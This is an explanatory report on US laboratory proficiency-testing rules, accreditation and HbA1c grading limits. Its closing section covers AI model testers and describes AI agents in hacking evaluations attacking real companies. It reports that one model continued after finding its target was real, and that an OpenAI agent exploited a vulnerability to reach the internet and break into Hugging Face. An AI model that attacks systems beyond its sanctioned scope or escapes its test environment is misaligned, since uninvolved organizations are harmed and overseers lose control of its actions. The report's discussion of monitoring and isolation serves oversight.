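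Anthony Killeen, a pathologist who studied these cases, asked Lusky how a laboratory could cheat on a test it did not perform. The question is fair when the second laboratory only does additional work, but a confirmatory result also shows whether the first laboratory's answer was right. If that result arrives before the deadline, the first laboratory can change its answer.

### What counted as intentional

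The penalty applied only to a laboratory that "intentionally refers" its samples, a phrase that neither the Act nor the rules defined. Laboratories argued that it meant intending to cheat, but CMS and the courts held that it meant intending to send the sample.

Gorsuch (2009), in *Wade Pediatrics v. Department of Health & Human Services*, ruled in a case about a children's practice in Oklahoma that had failed parts of two proficiency tests in 2005. A CMS investigator advised the practice to get training and compare its equipment with another laboratory's. In February 2006 a technician tested the proficiency testing samples at a nearby hospital and then again at the practice. The practice checked its answers at the hospital again in May. CMS revoked its certificate for a year.

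The practice said it was trying to improve and had reported its own results. Neil Gorsuch, then a federal appeals judge, accepted that its motives might have been good but upheld the penalty. He compared the practice, which had the hospital's results before it submitted its own, to a student who looks at a classmate's exam paper to check an answer.

It fits Victor Valley Community Hospital in California less well. In May 2007 CAP sent the hospital two bacteriology samples. A technician did the tests the hospital could perform and, on 14 June, sent both samples to Quest Diagnostics, a large commercial laboratory, for further work. She labelled them clearly as PT samples. Quest called CMS four days later and never tested the samples. The hospital reported its own results to CAP.

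CMS still revoked the hospital's certificate, and in October 2010 the HHS Departmental Appeals Board upheld the revocation and a two-year ban on the hospital's owners and laboratory director. The board reasoned that the technician knew what the samples were and asked Quest to analyse them, so the referral was intentional even though she had not hidden it. Her request included repeating the hospital's own tests, and the results were not due until 29 June. The hospital's honest report therefore didn't prove what it would have done if Quest had returned a different result.

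The hospital claimed that the technician was only trying to treat the samples like patients' specimens, but it hurt its own case by not calling her or anyone else to testify. It also said that it had a policy against referring proficiency testing samples, which undermined its claim that it found the rules confusing.

### Six samples at Ohio State

The case that helped to change the law involved a much larger laboratory, at the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center. It performed about 9.2 million patient tests and 9,200 proficiency tests a year, according to The Dark Report (2012), a newsletter for laboratory executives. On 15 February 2012, its staff sent a PT sample for Lyme disease to Mayo Medical Laboratories for a Western blot, although some of them had recognized it as a PT sample and said that it should stay in the laboratory.

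Mayo also recognized the sample, did not test it, and told Ohio State the next day that it would report the referral, as the rules required. Two weeks later, Ohio State's compliance manager discovered that a blood-culture PT sample had gone to another of the university's laboratories, which had its own certificate. She searched two years of records and found four more. The laboratory reported all of them.

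CMS inspected the laboratory in March. On 11 June it wrote that the violations put patients in immediate jeopardy and that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate on 10 August unless the university appealed. The laboratory's director, Amy Gewirtz, replied that the referrals were accidents, that the laboratories had not discussed results, and that no patient had been harmed. If Ohio State handled PT samples at the same rate throughout the period, the six referrals amounted to about one in every 3,500 samples.

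An experienced laboratory director, unnamed in The Dark Report, thought the penalty was too severe but could see why CMS was suspicious. A laboratory might make this mistake once or twice, but six referrals suggested a faulty procedure, and Ohio State had not fully explained why staff sent out those particular samples.

The university appealed, which delayed the revocation, then settled in January 2013 and kept its certificate. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2013) announced that it would pay $268,000, train its staff and appoint a new laboratory director. G2 Intelligence's *OSU Spends More Than $700,000 to Keep Lab Open* reports another $450,550 in legal fees, for a total of at least $718,550.

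Mayo was going to report the Lyme sample regardless of what Ohio State did, but the five blood cultures became known only because Ohio State looked for them. CMS told The Dark Report that it made no distinction between a laboratory that reported its own error and one that tried to cheat, because the Act did not provide for one. A congressional aide called self-reporting the worst thing a laboratory could do.

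The arithmetic supports the aide. CMS later estimated that revocation cost affected laboratories an average of $578,000 each. If officials have a 30 percent chance of discovering a concealed referral, staying silent has an expected cost of about $173,000, while reporting the referral costs the full $578,000. If laboratories that came forward faced only a $150,000 sanction, reporting would cost slightly less than staying silent.

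### The TEST Act and the 2014 rule

Congress amended the law in December 2012 with the Taking Essential Steps for Testing (TEST) Act. Under the Act, a laboratory that intentionally refers PT samples "may", rather than "shall", lose its certificate. HHS could also replace the two-year ban on owners and operators with a lighter sanction. The Act settled the argument about equal treatment by adding a ban on referring PT samples to the promise that laboratories must make.

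Jack Bierig, a lawyer who had represented laboratories in these cases, told Lusky in 2009 that CMS did not need a new law because the 1988 Act already let HHS impose intermediate sanctions "in lieu of" revocation. His reading is plausible for revocations that the Act permitted, but it is harder to apply to referral, for which the Act provided that the laboratory "shall" lose its certificate.

CMS published its new rule in May 2014, and it took effect on 1 July (CMS, 2014). *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban* (G2 Intelligence, 2015) describes the three categories of sanctions as follows.

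| Category | What the laboratory did | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported another laboratory's results as its own, or referred samples again within a period covering the two previous inspection cycles | Revocation for at least a year, a ban on the owner or operator for at least a year, and possibly a fine |
| 2 | Reported its own results, but received the other laboratory's results before the deadline | Suspension or limitation of the certificate for less than a year, a fine and a plan of correction, with state monitoring if the certificate is suspended |
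| 3 | Referred samples but received no results before the deadline | A fine and a plan of correction that includes training |

The categories depend on what the laboratory could have done with the other laboratory's answer, which is easier to establish than an employee's motive. Under them, Victor Valley would probably have faced a fine and training instead of losing its certificate for a year, because it never received results from Quest. Wade Pediatrics received the hospital's results twice, so it could still have lost its certificate.

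CMS also allowed exceptions to the ban on owners. A hospital group could keep its other laboratories open if they had no part in the referral and patients would not be at risk. The exception does not cover a laboratory that received a PT sample from a sister laboratory and failed to report it. In a separate rule, CMS proposed that a first referral for confirmatory testing would not count as intentional if staff had followed a legally correct written procedure.

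The American Hospital Association and the American Clinical Laboratory Association complained that CMS had not used all the discretion Congress gave it, according to G2 Intelligence's *Lab Group, Hospitals Say CMS Needs More Discretion in CLIA Enforcement*. The rule also did little for laboratories that reported themselves. In category 2, if inspectors find earlier referrals that CMS had not cited, CMS must suspend the certificate rather than limit it. A laboratory that searched its old records, as Ohio State did, could therefore make its own penalty worse.

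CMS expected the lighter sanctions to apply to about six laboratories a year. It estimated that they would cost each laboratory $150,000 on average, $428,000 less than revocation, for a total saving of about $2.6 million a year. These figures cover only the laboratories' costs. They leave out the effects on patients who have to go elsewhere when a laboratory closes, and any increase in cheating because the penalty is milder.

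One reasonable argument for a harsh penalty is that most cheating probably goes undiscovered, because nobody from outside watches a laboratory analyse its PT samples, and a small fine that is rarely imposed would deter few people. Some laboratories did change their answers. In a Texas case, CMS's evidence included a note that a Planned Parenthood laboratory had changed its answer for an Rh blood-group sample from positive to negative, matching a San Angelo laboratory's answer. G2 Intelligence's *Texas Laboratory Has Certificate Revoked for Proficiency Testing Violations* reports that the judge accepted the laboratory's denial of wrongdoing but upheld the revocation. He said that the TEST Act allowed leniency but did not require it, and that it did not apply to violations that predated it.

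But the harsh penalty fell most easily on laboratories that were not hiding anything. Quest and Mayo recognized the samples as PT and reported them. A laboratory that wanted to cheat could put a patient's name on the sample, and the receiving laboratory would have no reason to call CMS. Amy Daniels, who managed investigations for CAP's accreditation program, told Lusky that she had not seen one referral case in which a CAP laboratory intended to cheat. CAP might not have discovered the careful cheats, so her experience is better evidence of who got caught than of how common cheating was. A harsher penalty would not have exposed the careful cheats, but occasional blind samples might have.

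The mandatory penalty also encouraged private bargaining. Congressional aides told The Dark Report that CMS had pressed laboratories to settle or face harsher penalties, and that some hospitals had to pay a competitor to run their laboratory for two years. Patients' tests would then be run on the same instruments by mostly the same staff, under a different owner. The 2014 rule at least made the lesser penalties public and set conditions for them.

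CMS continued to revoke certificates. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Medicos Para La Familia* (2019), a Tennessee laboratory contested a revocation over samples from March 2015, when the new rule was in force. CMS's *2019 Laboratory Registry* lists a milder penalty for a New Haven laboratory, which lost permission to test only for the two hormones whose samples it had referred.

### How the government checks accreditors

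CMS does not inspect most hospital laboratories itself, so it may depend on a private accreditor to notice a referral and judge how serious it is. In a Missouri case described by HHS, the Joint Commission learned that another hospital had tested a cancer centre's PT samples before the centre submitted its results. The commission decided that this was not an intentional referral and accredited the laboratory, but had to tell CMS, which then asked state inspectors to investigate.

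To keep its federal approval, an accreditor must use qualified inspectors and give HHS 30 days' notice before it changes its standards. If HHS withdraws approval, the accreditor's laboratories can normally continue for 60 days while they look for another route to certification. This protects patients, but removing a large accreditor would force thousands of laboratories to find a new inspector at the same time.

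For its yearly evaluation of an accreditor, HHS reinspects a sample of the accreditor's laboratories and calculates what the Code of Federal Regulations calls the rate of disparity. This is the percentage of reinspected laboratories in which HHS finds a serious deficiency that the accreditor missed and that was probably present when the accreditor visited. A rate of 20 percent or more triggers a review of the accreditor's approval, and evidence of widespread problems can trigger one at a lower rate.

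The Code gives an example in which the government reinspects 200 laboratories and finds serious deficiencies in 60. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies in 22 of those 60 and missed the other 38, or 63 percent. The rate of disparity is calculated by dividing the 38 by all 200 laboratories, which gives 19 percent, just below the threshold.

The formula explains why. Let f be the share of reinspected laboratories with a serious deficiency, and m the share of those that the accreditor missed. The rate of disparity is

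d = f × m

If 10 percent of laboratories have serious deficiencies, d cannot exceed 10 percent, even if the accreditor misses every one. An accreditor can therefore reach the threshold only if at least a fifth of its laboratories are seriously deficient. The share missed, m, would better measure the inspectors' skill, although it would be less precise when few laboratories are deficient.

With 200 reinspections, a measured rate of 19 percent has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 20 percent. The measure also depends on government inspectors finding the deficiencies, because an accreditor gets a good score if they overlook the same problems it did.

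### Maryland General Hospital and the GAO report

In 2004 the public learned that Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore had given more than 450 patients HIV and hepatitis results that might be wrong. For over a year, laboratory staff had reported results even when the analyser's readings for control samples were outside their limits. CAP had inspected and accredited the laboratory during that period. State inspectors uncovered the problem only after a former employee complained.

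A periodic inspection relies heavily on records and on what staff are willing to say. If employees override a failed control and file the result as normal, an inspector may see nothing wrong. The employees know, but they may fear for their jobs or not know whom to tell.

A congressional committee asked GAO to investigate, and GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) concluded that oversight was too weak to ensure that laboratories met federal requirements. Laboratories often knew when inspectors were coming and had time to prepare. Inspectors sometimes put educating laboratories ahead of reporting their deficiencies. The share of laboratories with serious deficiencies varied widely from state to state, which suggested that inspectors applied the rules differently. That variation also makes the rate of disparity a less reliable measure of accreditors' performance, because state inspectors do most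 of CMS's reinspections.

GAO also objected to how CMS checked accreditors. Some reinspections took place during the accreditor's own visit, so the accreditor's inspectors knew they were being checked. CMS was late in reviewing whether accreditors' standards were still as strict as its own, which it blamed on a staff shortage.

CMS rarely imposed sanctions. It proposed many that never took effect, including some against laboratories with the same serious deficiency in consecutive inspections. CMS could argue that a proposed sanction worked if the laboratory fixed the problem in time, which is a good defence for a first deficiency but a poor one for a deficiency that returns at the next inspection.

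About 36,000 laboratories had to be inspected every two years, but GAO (2006) told a House subcommittee that there was too little information to determine the extent of serious quality problems among them. Each accreditor used its own standards and categories, so nobody could combine their findings into a national figure.

CMS accepted most of GAO's recommendations. COLA, an accreditor that mainly serves doctors' offices, was more critical. CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality* (2006) reports that COLA's chief executive, Douglas Beigel, told the subcommittee GAO had ignored data showing that serious deficiencies declined in laboratories COLA had inspected over several years. The data may well show real improvement, but they came from COLA's own inspectors, whose ability to find deficiencies was part of what GAO was questioning. Laboratories that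 closed or left COLA would also drop out of the comparison.

CAP began making routine inspections without notice in 2006 and required laboratories to display instructions for reporting concerns. Unannounced visits make it harder for laboratories to tidy up beforehand, and complaints can reveal problems that are hidden in the records. Daniels told Lusky in 2009 that CAP had received more reports of PT referral in the previous three years than before, which she attributed to greater awareness of the ban.

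### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run many tests on a few drops of blood using its own device, the Edison. In October 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos used the Edison for only a small share of its tests and ran the rest on other companies' analysers. Former employees and internal emails cited by the newspaper also alleged that in early 2014 the laboratory had tested some PT samples on both the Edison and other companies' analysers, and the results differed. When staff asked which results to submit, a senior executive reportedly told them the samples should never have been run on the Edison.

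If the laboratory mainly used the Edison for those tests on patients, submitting results from other machines would have broken the rule that PT samples go on the laboratory's usual instrument, and the scores would not have shown how well the Edison performed. Theranos denied breaking the rules. It argued that no other laboratory used its technology, so it had no peer group for comparison, and that it checked the device's accuracy by other means. The lack of a peer group is a real difficulty for a new device, but it would not justify presenting one machine's results as evidence about another.

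Federal inspectors separately visited the company's laboratory in Newark, California, in late 2015 and found that it failed to meet five of the main CLIA conditions. These covered its blood-cell and clotting tests, testing systems, director, technical supervisors and testing staff. The inspectors found that the problems in the blood-cell and clotting tests put patients in immediate jeopardy. None of the five was the condition on PT, so the sanctions did not depend on whether the newspaper's allegation was true.

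In July 2016 CMS announced it would revoke the Theranos laboratory's certificate, fine the company and cancel its Medicare and Medicaid payments. The revocation would bar its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or operating a laboratory for two years. Theranos appealed, then closed its laboratories that October. In an April 2017 settlement, it agreed to pay $30,000, about a ninth of what Ohio State had paid over six misdirected samples, and to stay out of the laboratory business for two years. In return, CMS withdrew the revocation.

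## Haemoglobin A1c enters the federal rules, 2019 to 2026

The federal list of tests that require PT changed little for thirty years after 1992. It omitted HbA1c and troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. CMS proposed an update on 4 February 2019 but needed an extra year to finish it because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The final rule, CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), appeared on 11 July 2022. PT providers needed time to produce new samples, so the main changes took effect two years later. Laboratories began to follow them in the January 2025 PT cycle, according to Miller's *Get ready for proficiency testing changes*, which describes the rule as the first major update since 1992.

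For HbA1c, the update brought federal proficiency testing of laboratories into conflict with the pressure on manufacturers. CAP was failing laboratories whose results were more than 6 percent from a reference value, which gave the manufacturers supplying them a reason to improve their tests. Once HbA1c was on the federal list, CAP would have to use the federal limit, which CMS proposed to set at 10 percent.

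### How CMS chose 29 new tests

The 1988 Act requires PT for every test unless a proficiency test "cannot reasonably be developed". CMS treated this as a question of cost and benefit, and narrowed the list of candidate tests in four steps.

| Criterion | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| At least three of the 11 PT programs already offered samples | 199 |
| At least 500,000 tests a year nationally, or special clinical importance | 73 |
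| Importance to patients and public health | 34 |
| Cost and feasibility of supplying five samples three times a year | 29 |

CMS judged each test's importance partly by counting the practice guidelines for it, and found 31 for HbA1c and 27 for troponin. It acknowledged that the count could not show whether the guidelines agreed with one another. CMS also checked each test's FDA risk class and hospitals' lists of critical values, which are results so extreme that a doctor may have to act at once.

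The test volume estimates dated from 2009, so they were about fifteen years old when laboratories had to comply. CMS also left out high-sensitivity troponin tests, because they were uncommon when it wrote the proposal and too few PT programs offered them. It excluded vitamin D because the methods were not standardized enough to support PT. That is a sensible practical reason, but the exclusion exempts a test on which laboratories are especially likely to disagree.

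CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024), a memo to state inspectors, lists the added analytes, including HbA1c, two forms of troponin, directly measured LDL cholesterol, ferritin, testosterone and vitamin B12. CMS also removed five analytes that doctors now rarely order.

Laboratories already had to check the accuracy of the added tests twice a year, and many bought PT samples voluntarily. Brad Karon, who had written about CAP's orders to cease testing, told Miller that laboratories without accreditation often did PT only for regulated analytes. Those laboratories probably had the most new work.

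### Aiming for a 1 to 2 percent miss rate

CMS also tightened many existing limits. According to CAP, the limit for triglycerides fell from 25 to 15 percent, for glucose from 10 to 8 percent, and for potassium from 0.5 to 0.3 millimoles per litre.

For many analytes, the old limit was three standard deviations of the group's own results. Groups using imprecise methods therefore got wider limits, which made the test easier to pass. CMS replaced nearly all of these with fixed limits, mostly percentages. It argued that fixed limits would also discourage laboratories from choosing a PT provider for its leniency.

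To set each limit, CMS started with biological variation, which is how much an analyte naturally differs between people and in one person over time. A small measurement error matters less if a healthy person's level changes a lot from week to week. PT programs then regraded two years of past results under several possible limits, and CMS looked for a limit that 1 to 2 percent of results would fall outside.

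If all laboratories were equally good and their errors were independent, they would fail about 0.1 to 0.4 percent of events, according to the failure formula. Even at 0.4 percent, a laboratory's chance of failing two events out of three would be below one in 20,000.

CMS warned that it could not predict the number of failures precisely, partly because failures are not spread randomly across laboratories. Suppose 4 percent of laboratories miss half of their samples and the rest miss none. The average miss rate is still 2 percent, but laboratories fail about 3 percent of events, roughly eight times as many as if every laboratory missed 2 percent of its samples. About nine in ten of the weak laboratories would fail at least two of any three events. At the same average miss rate, PT could therefore catch almost no laboratories or most of a small group of bad ones.

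This approach ties the limit to what laboratories can already do. CMS had data on biological variation for 53 of the analytes with percentage limits. For 19 of them, it proposed a looser limit than the data supported, because current methods could not meet a stricter one. For LDL cholesterol, commenters wanted 12 percent, the accuracy target of the National Cholesterol Education Program, but CMS kept 20 percent after PT programs ran more simulations. Such limits can identify a laboratory that is much worse than the others, but they are much less useful when all the laboratories are inaccurate.

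CMS proposed that PT programs record any changes laboratories made to their online answers before the deadline, which would have helped expose cheating. In some PT referral cases, laboratories had changed their answers after receiving another laboratory's results. CMS dropped the proposal after the programs and accreditors objected to the cost and difficulty.

### The argument over 10 percent

According to Genzen and Sacks, the organizations that objected to the HbA1c proposal included the American Diabetes Association, the American Heart Association and the American College of Physicians. Many commenters wanted a limit of 6 percent, and several wanted 5 percent. They feared that manufacturers would let their kits become less accurate if the government accepted errors of 10 percent. The diabetes association also sent a delegation to CMS.

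Some commenters asked CMS not to change the current 6 percent limit, but CAP had set that limit, and there was no federal one. Other providers were much more lenient. The American Proficiency Institute, for example, graded HbA1c at 20 percent, according to Medical Lab Management's *A Primer on 2024 CAP Chemistry Standards*. CMS's proposal would have halved the allowable error for the institute's customers and raised it for CAP's.

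The choice matters a great deal to the laboratory in the earlier example, whose results average 4 percent too high with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The table compares that laboratory with an unbiased one that has the same standard deviation, when both are graded against a reference value.

| Limit | Biased laboratory misses a sample | Biased laboratory fails an event | Biased laboratory fails at least two of three events | Unbiased laboratory fails an event |
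|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 8% | 9.1% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 6% | 25% | 37% | 31% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 37% | 61% | 66% | 7.5% |

With a limit of 10 percent, PT would almost never catch the biased laboratory. With a limit of 6 percent, it would catch that laboratory within a year about 31 percent of the time, and the unbiased laboratory would fail about one event in fifty. A limit of 5 percent would catch the biased laboratory more often, but the unbiased one would also fail many more events.

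CMS rejected a 6 percent limit for three main reasons. It said that PT exists to find laboratories that perform worse than their peers, and that manufacturers and standardization programs should not treat the limits as accuracy goals. It also said that many PT samples are not commutable, so a laboratory might fail even though its patients' results were right. Finally, it did not want a strict limit to reduce patients' access to an important test.

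The concern about samples is reasonable, because a laboratory can fail on them without having given patients wrong results. Suppose a freeze-dried sample reads 5 percent too high on an instrument that measures fresh blood correctly, and the laboratory's standard deviation is 2 percent. If graded against the reference value, the laboratory would fail about 49 percent of events at a 6 percent limit, 4 percent at 8 percent, and almost none at 10 percent.

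But a PT provider can avoid the problem by grading against a peer group. CMS's rule allows this without first proving that the sample is at fault, because proving it is expensive and slow. In the first simulations, laboratories with non-commutable samples did worse, particularly at limits below 10 percent. CMS thought the samples might be responsible, but also suggested that these laboratories might use different methods. If those methods were less accurate, a stricter limit would have detected a real fault.

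CMS was inconsistent about whether PT should put pressure on manufacturers. For blood lead, it cut the fixed part of the limit from 4 to 2 micrograms per decilitre and expected manufacturers of inaccurate analysers to improve them before the rule took effect. When commenters worried that some products would not meet other new limits, CMS replied that "these changes should drive the health care system toward more accurate methods." For HbA1c, however, it did not believe that a loose limit would let accuracy deteriorate.

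CMS's best defence was that HbA1c kits had improved without any federal PT requirement, so a federal limit need not stop them from improving further. This argument depended on CAP and NGSP still demanding more than the government did, which CMS said accreditation organizations were free to do.

One PT program suggested a limit of 6 percent for commutable samples and 10 percent for the rest, but CMS wanted a single limit. It asked the PT programs to run new simulations at 5, 6, 8 and 10 percent. The results were better than before, perhaps because testing had improved. CMS settled on 8 percent, which Genzen and Sacks describe as essentially a compromise.

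The argument over the percentage limit drew attention away from the choice of target value, which can matter more. If the 4 percent bias in the example comes from the kit, a laboratory graded against a peer group using the same kit, with a 6 percent limit, has about a 0.1 percent chance of failing two of three events. With an 8 percent limit and a reference value as the target, the chance is 1.4 percent. The looser limit with a reference value is therefore more likely to expose a biased kit than the tighter limit with a peer-group target.

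### Grading the same results twice

CAP is both a PT provider and an accreditor. As a provider, it must grade regulated analytes against the federal limit and cannot fail a laboratory that meets that limit, but it can require greater accuracy as an accreditor. Since the first survey of 2025, CAP has therefore graded HbA1c results twice, against the federal limit of 8 percent and against its own limit of 6 percent for accreditation.

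The 6 percent requirement applies to CAP-accredited laboratories that use accuracy-based PT, which grades results on whole-blood samples against a reference value. Other laboratories must meet only the 8 percent limit. David Sacks told NGSP's 2025 forum he was surprised that no laboratories had called CAP about the change.

Accounts differ on what laboratories must do about the 6 percent grade. Genzen and Sacks wrote in 2024 that CAP would not report the grade to accreditation agencies, and that a laboratory could satisfy the new inspection item by reviewing its 6 percent evaluation. NGSP (2026) describes a stricter requirement, that laboratories show evidence of passing at 6 percent and document corrective action for any results outside that limit. Both versions require the laboratory to review its errors, but neither makes failing at the 6 percent limit a federal violation.

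The biased laboratory in the example would therefore have a problem to investigate after about 37 percent of events, but an unsatisfactory legal score after only 7 percent. Before 2025, failing HbA1c did not count towards federal PT sanctions. The new rule lets the government penalise the worst laboratories, but the pressure on moderately biased ones still comes from CAP.

CAP's inspection item applies only to accuracy-based PT, so a laboratory with a biased kit could avoid both the 6 percent limit and comparison with the reference value by switching to a provider that grades by peer group.

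So far, most laboratories in CAP's main survey have had no need to do so. Rohlfing (2026), in *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data*, reports that 97.0 to 98.5 percent of laboratories passed at the 6 percent limit on each of the five samples in the first survey of 2026. Rohlfing's August update gives a range of 96.8 to 98.8 percent for the second survey, the same as in early 2025.

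Averaged over the five samples, about 2.2 percent of results missed a 6 percent limit in the first survey of 2026, and 1.9 percent in the second. That limit would have come close to CMS's aim of a 1 to 2 percent miss rate, at least among laboratories testing whole blood. The spread of all results in these surveys was about 2.6 percent. If errors are normally distributed around the target, only about 0.2 percent of results would miss an 8 percent limit.

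CAP's data so far show no sign of the decline in manufacturers' accuracy that the commenters feared. The spread among laboratories was between 2.5 and 3.0 percent in 2024, the last year before the change, and stayed in that range in the first two surveys of 2026. But this is a weak test of their prediction, because manufacturers still need to meet NGSP's 5 percent criterion for certification, and many of their customers are still held to a 6 percent limit. If accuracy did slip, it would probably do so first in kits sold mainly to laboratories outside CAP's system.

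The difference between the two limits already matters for some products. In the second survey of 2026, 205 laboratories used Tosoh's G8 analyser to test a sample with a reference value of 8.01 percent HbA1c. Their average was 8.35, about 4.2 percent too high, with a spread of 1.7 percent. If the errors were normally distributed, about 16 percent of the results would fall outside the 6 percent limit, but fewer than 2 percent would fall outside the 8 percent limit. The same analyser read about 4 percent too high on a similar sample in the first survey.

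A laboratory with such an analyser would usually receive a satisfactory federal grade, but its 6 percent grade gives it a reason to complain to the manufacturer or buy another product. In the first survey of 2026, the lowest pass rate for any method at 6 percent was 77.3 percent, so a few methods still perform far worse than average.

The federal rule made grading stricter for American Proficiency Institute customers. The institute's *CLIA Regulated Analytes* (2026) lists a limit of 8 percent, down from 20 percent. A laboratory with a standard deviation of 3 percent, graded against a reference value, is now likely to fail once its bias approaches 8 percent. Under the 20 percent limit, the same laboratory would almost never have failed, even with a bias of 10 percent.

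The rule did not extend PT to waived HbA1c devices. Two commenters asked CMS to require PT for all tests, but CMS replied that the Act exempts laboratories with a certificate of waiver. An exempt laboratory can still volunteer for PT, but it can face sanctions for referral if it intentionally sends a PT sample to another laboratory. Some commenters thought this would discourage volunteers, though CMS saw no reason to expect that. According to NGSP, the 8 percent federal limit and CAP's 6 percent requirement were both still in force in August 2026.

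### Tests that laboratories develop themselves

Some laboratories design and perform their own tests instead of using a manufacturer's kit, which makes them both the vendor and the user. These laboratory-developed tests are common for rare genetic conditions and new cancer markers, where there may be no commercial kit.

FDA had long held that these tests were medical devices, but it generally did not enforce its device rules against them. On 6 May 2024 it published a rule that would have ended this policy in stages over four years. The rule changed the definition of diagnostic products to include those made by laboratories. FDA did not plan to require premarket review of tests already in use unless laboratories changed them significantly, but many new tests would have needed it.

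The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued FDA over the rule. Laboratories argued that the cost of FDA review would force them to give up tests that served few patients. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas, vacated the rule. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service rather than a device, and that Congress had set up CLIA to regulate laboratory services. CLIA, which regulates laboratories, thus became an argument against applying the device law, which regulates manufacturers. FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulation.

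The ruling did not change FDA's authority over commercial kits. It also left laboratory-developed tests under CLIA, because the PT requirement applies whether or not FDA has cleared a method. A laboratory that develops its own HbA1c method must still meet the 8 percent limit.

Most specialized genetic tests do not measure regulated analytes, however, so the laboratory establishes and checks their performance itself. If no other laboratory performs the same test, the laboratory has no peers to compare its results with, a difficulty that Theranos had raised. CLIA inspectors also do not assess whether a result predicts the disease that the laboratory says it does. FDA would have examined that in a premarket review.

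The argument about cost is strongest for rare tests, where a long review could leave patients with no test, and weaker for a common test that a laboratory designs even though an accurate commercial kit is available. The ruling applies equally to both, so outside certification depends on state law, an accreditor's demands or the laboratory's own choice. Few laboratories choose it for HbA1c. According to NGSP, only about 130 laboratories hold its certificates, most of them outside the United States.

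## The first schemes to accredit AI testers, 2024 to 2026

An American laboratory needs a federal certificate before it can measure a patient's glucose, but a firm needs no similar certificate to test whether an AI model can break into computer networks. Between 2024 and 2026, governments and private bodies began to set standards for AI testers and auditors. A tester gives a model tasks and measures what it does, while an auditor checks whether a developer has the safety controls it claims to have, and one organization can do both.

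### Who tests frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers, government institutes, non-profits and private contractors test them.

Developers can see everything about their own models, but they gain from a good result. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, use public money and generally rely on developers for early access. In August 2026 the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss a voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests. The rules were unpublished, according to the Reuters report *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Officials told the companies that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters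 anyone can download.

METR is a non-profit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete. In 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR used about $400,000 of credits to run OpenAI's models for the investigation, according to a news article reposted by the California State Senate as *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as those in the attack. METR therefore depended on the company it was investigating for its tools and much of the cost of running them.

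Contractors work for the developers and sometimes host the tests on their own machines. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, is one of the few that specialize in advanced security tests. Investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When a developer gives an outsider more access, the two usually negotiate a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

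A medical patient wants a correct result, but a developer that pays for a test of its own model may prefer a reassuring one. Skill alone therefore doesn't make an AI tester trustworthy, so most of the new schemes have rules about payment and conflicts of interest.

### Tests that reached real computers

Irregular's work includes building imitation networks where a model can act as a hacker without harming anyone. In 2026 it emerged that some of these networks had been connected to the internet by mistake, and that models had attacked real organizations.

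Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In six of them, its model Claude had compromised live systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner had built all four.

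The companies broadly agree on the cause. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left the machines open to the internet, although the models were told they had no access. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a case in which Meta's model exploited a weakness in another company's service. OpenAI also attributed its case to an incorrectly configured test environment. Irregular said that the same fault in the test environment caused all these cases, and that none was a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of a sealed system.

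Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular would not say on 7 August whether the fault had affected other clients. The company published an account of the fault a week later, but according to The Blaze, the account did not give the total number of attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like a single incident.

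Google turned out to be a fourth affected client. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular says it told all four developers in late July. The developers disclosed their cases separately, with Google last. By contrast, a medical laboratory must tell the government if it receives another laboratory's proficiency testing sample.

Some specialists thought the seriousness of the incidents was exaggerated, because the models' task was to find and exploit weaknesses in a realistic environment. According to StartupCafe, specialists also said that someone should have monitored the outgoing traffic and stopped the tests immediately. The second point seems stronger, since a firm that tests hacking skills should expect its models to attack whatever they can reach. The Blaze reports that in some runs Claude found evidence that its target was real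 and continued anyway, so a tester cannot rely on the model to notice the mistake.

A tester's competence therefore affects safety as well as accuracy. A badly adjusted analyser gives a medical laboratory's own patients wrong results, but a badly isolated AI test can damage an uninvolved company. The fault also spread as a wrong calibrator value does, because several developers had used the same supplier.

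An examiner who only watched tests would probably have missed the problem. It showed up in six of 141,006 runs, so an examiner who watched 100 runs chosen at random would have had about a 0.4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. Trying to connect to the internet from the test machines would have been a much better check, because it could reveal the fault before any model ran.

That check would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. A tester working with an agent that can do this also needs to monitor the test while it runs and be able to stop it.

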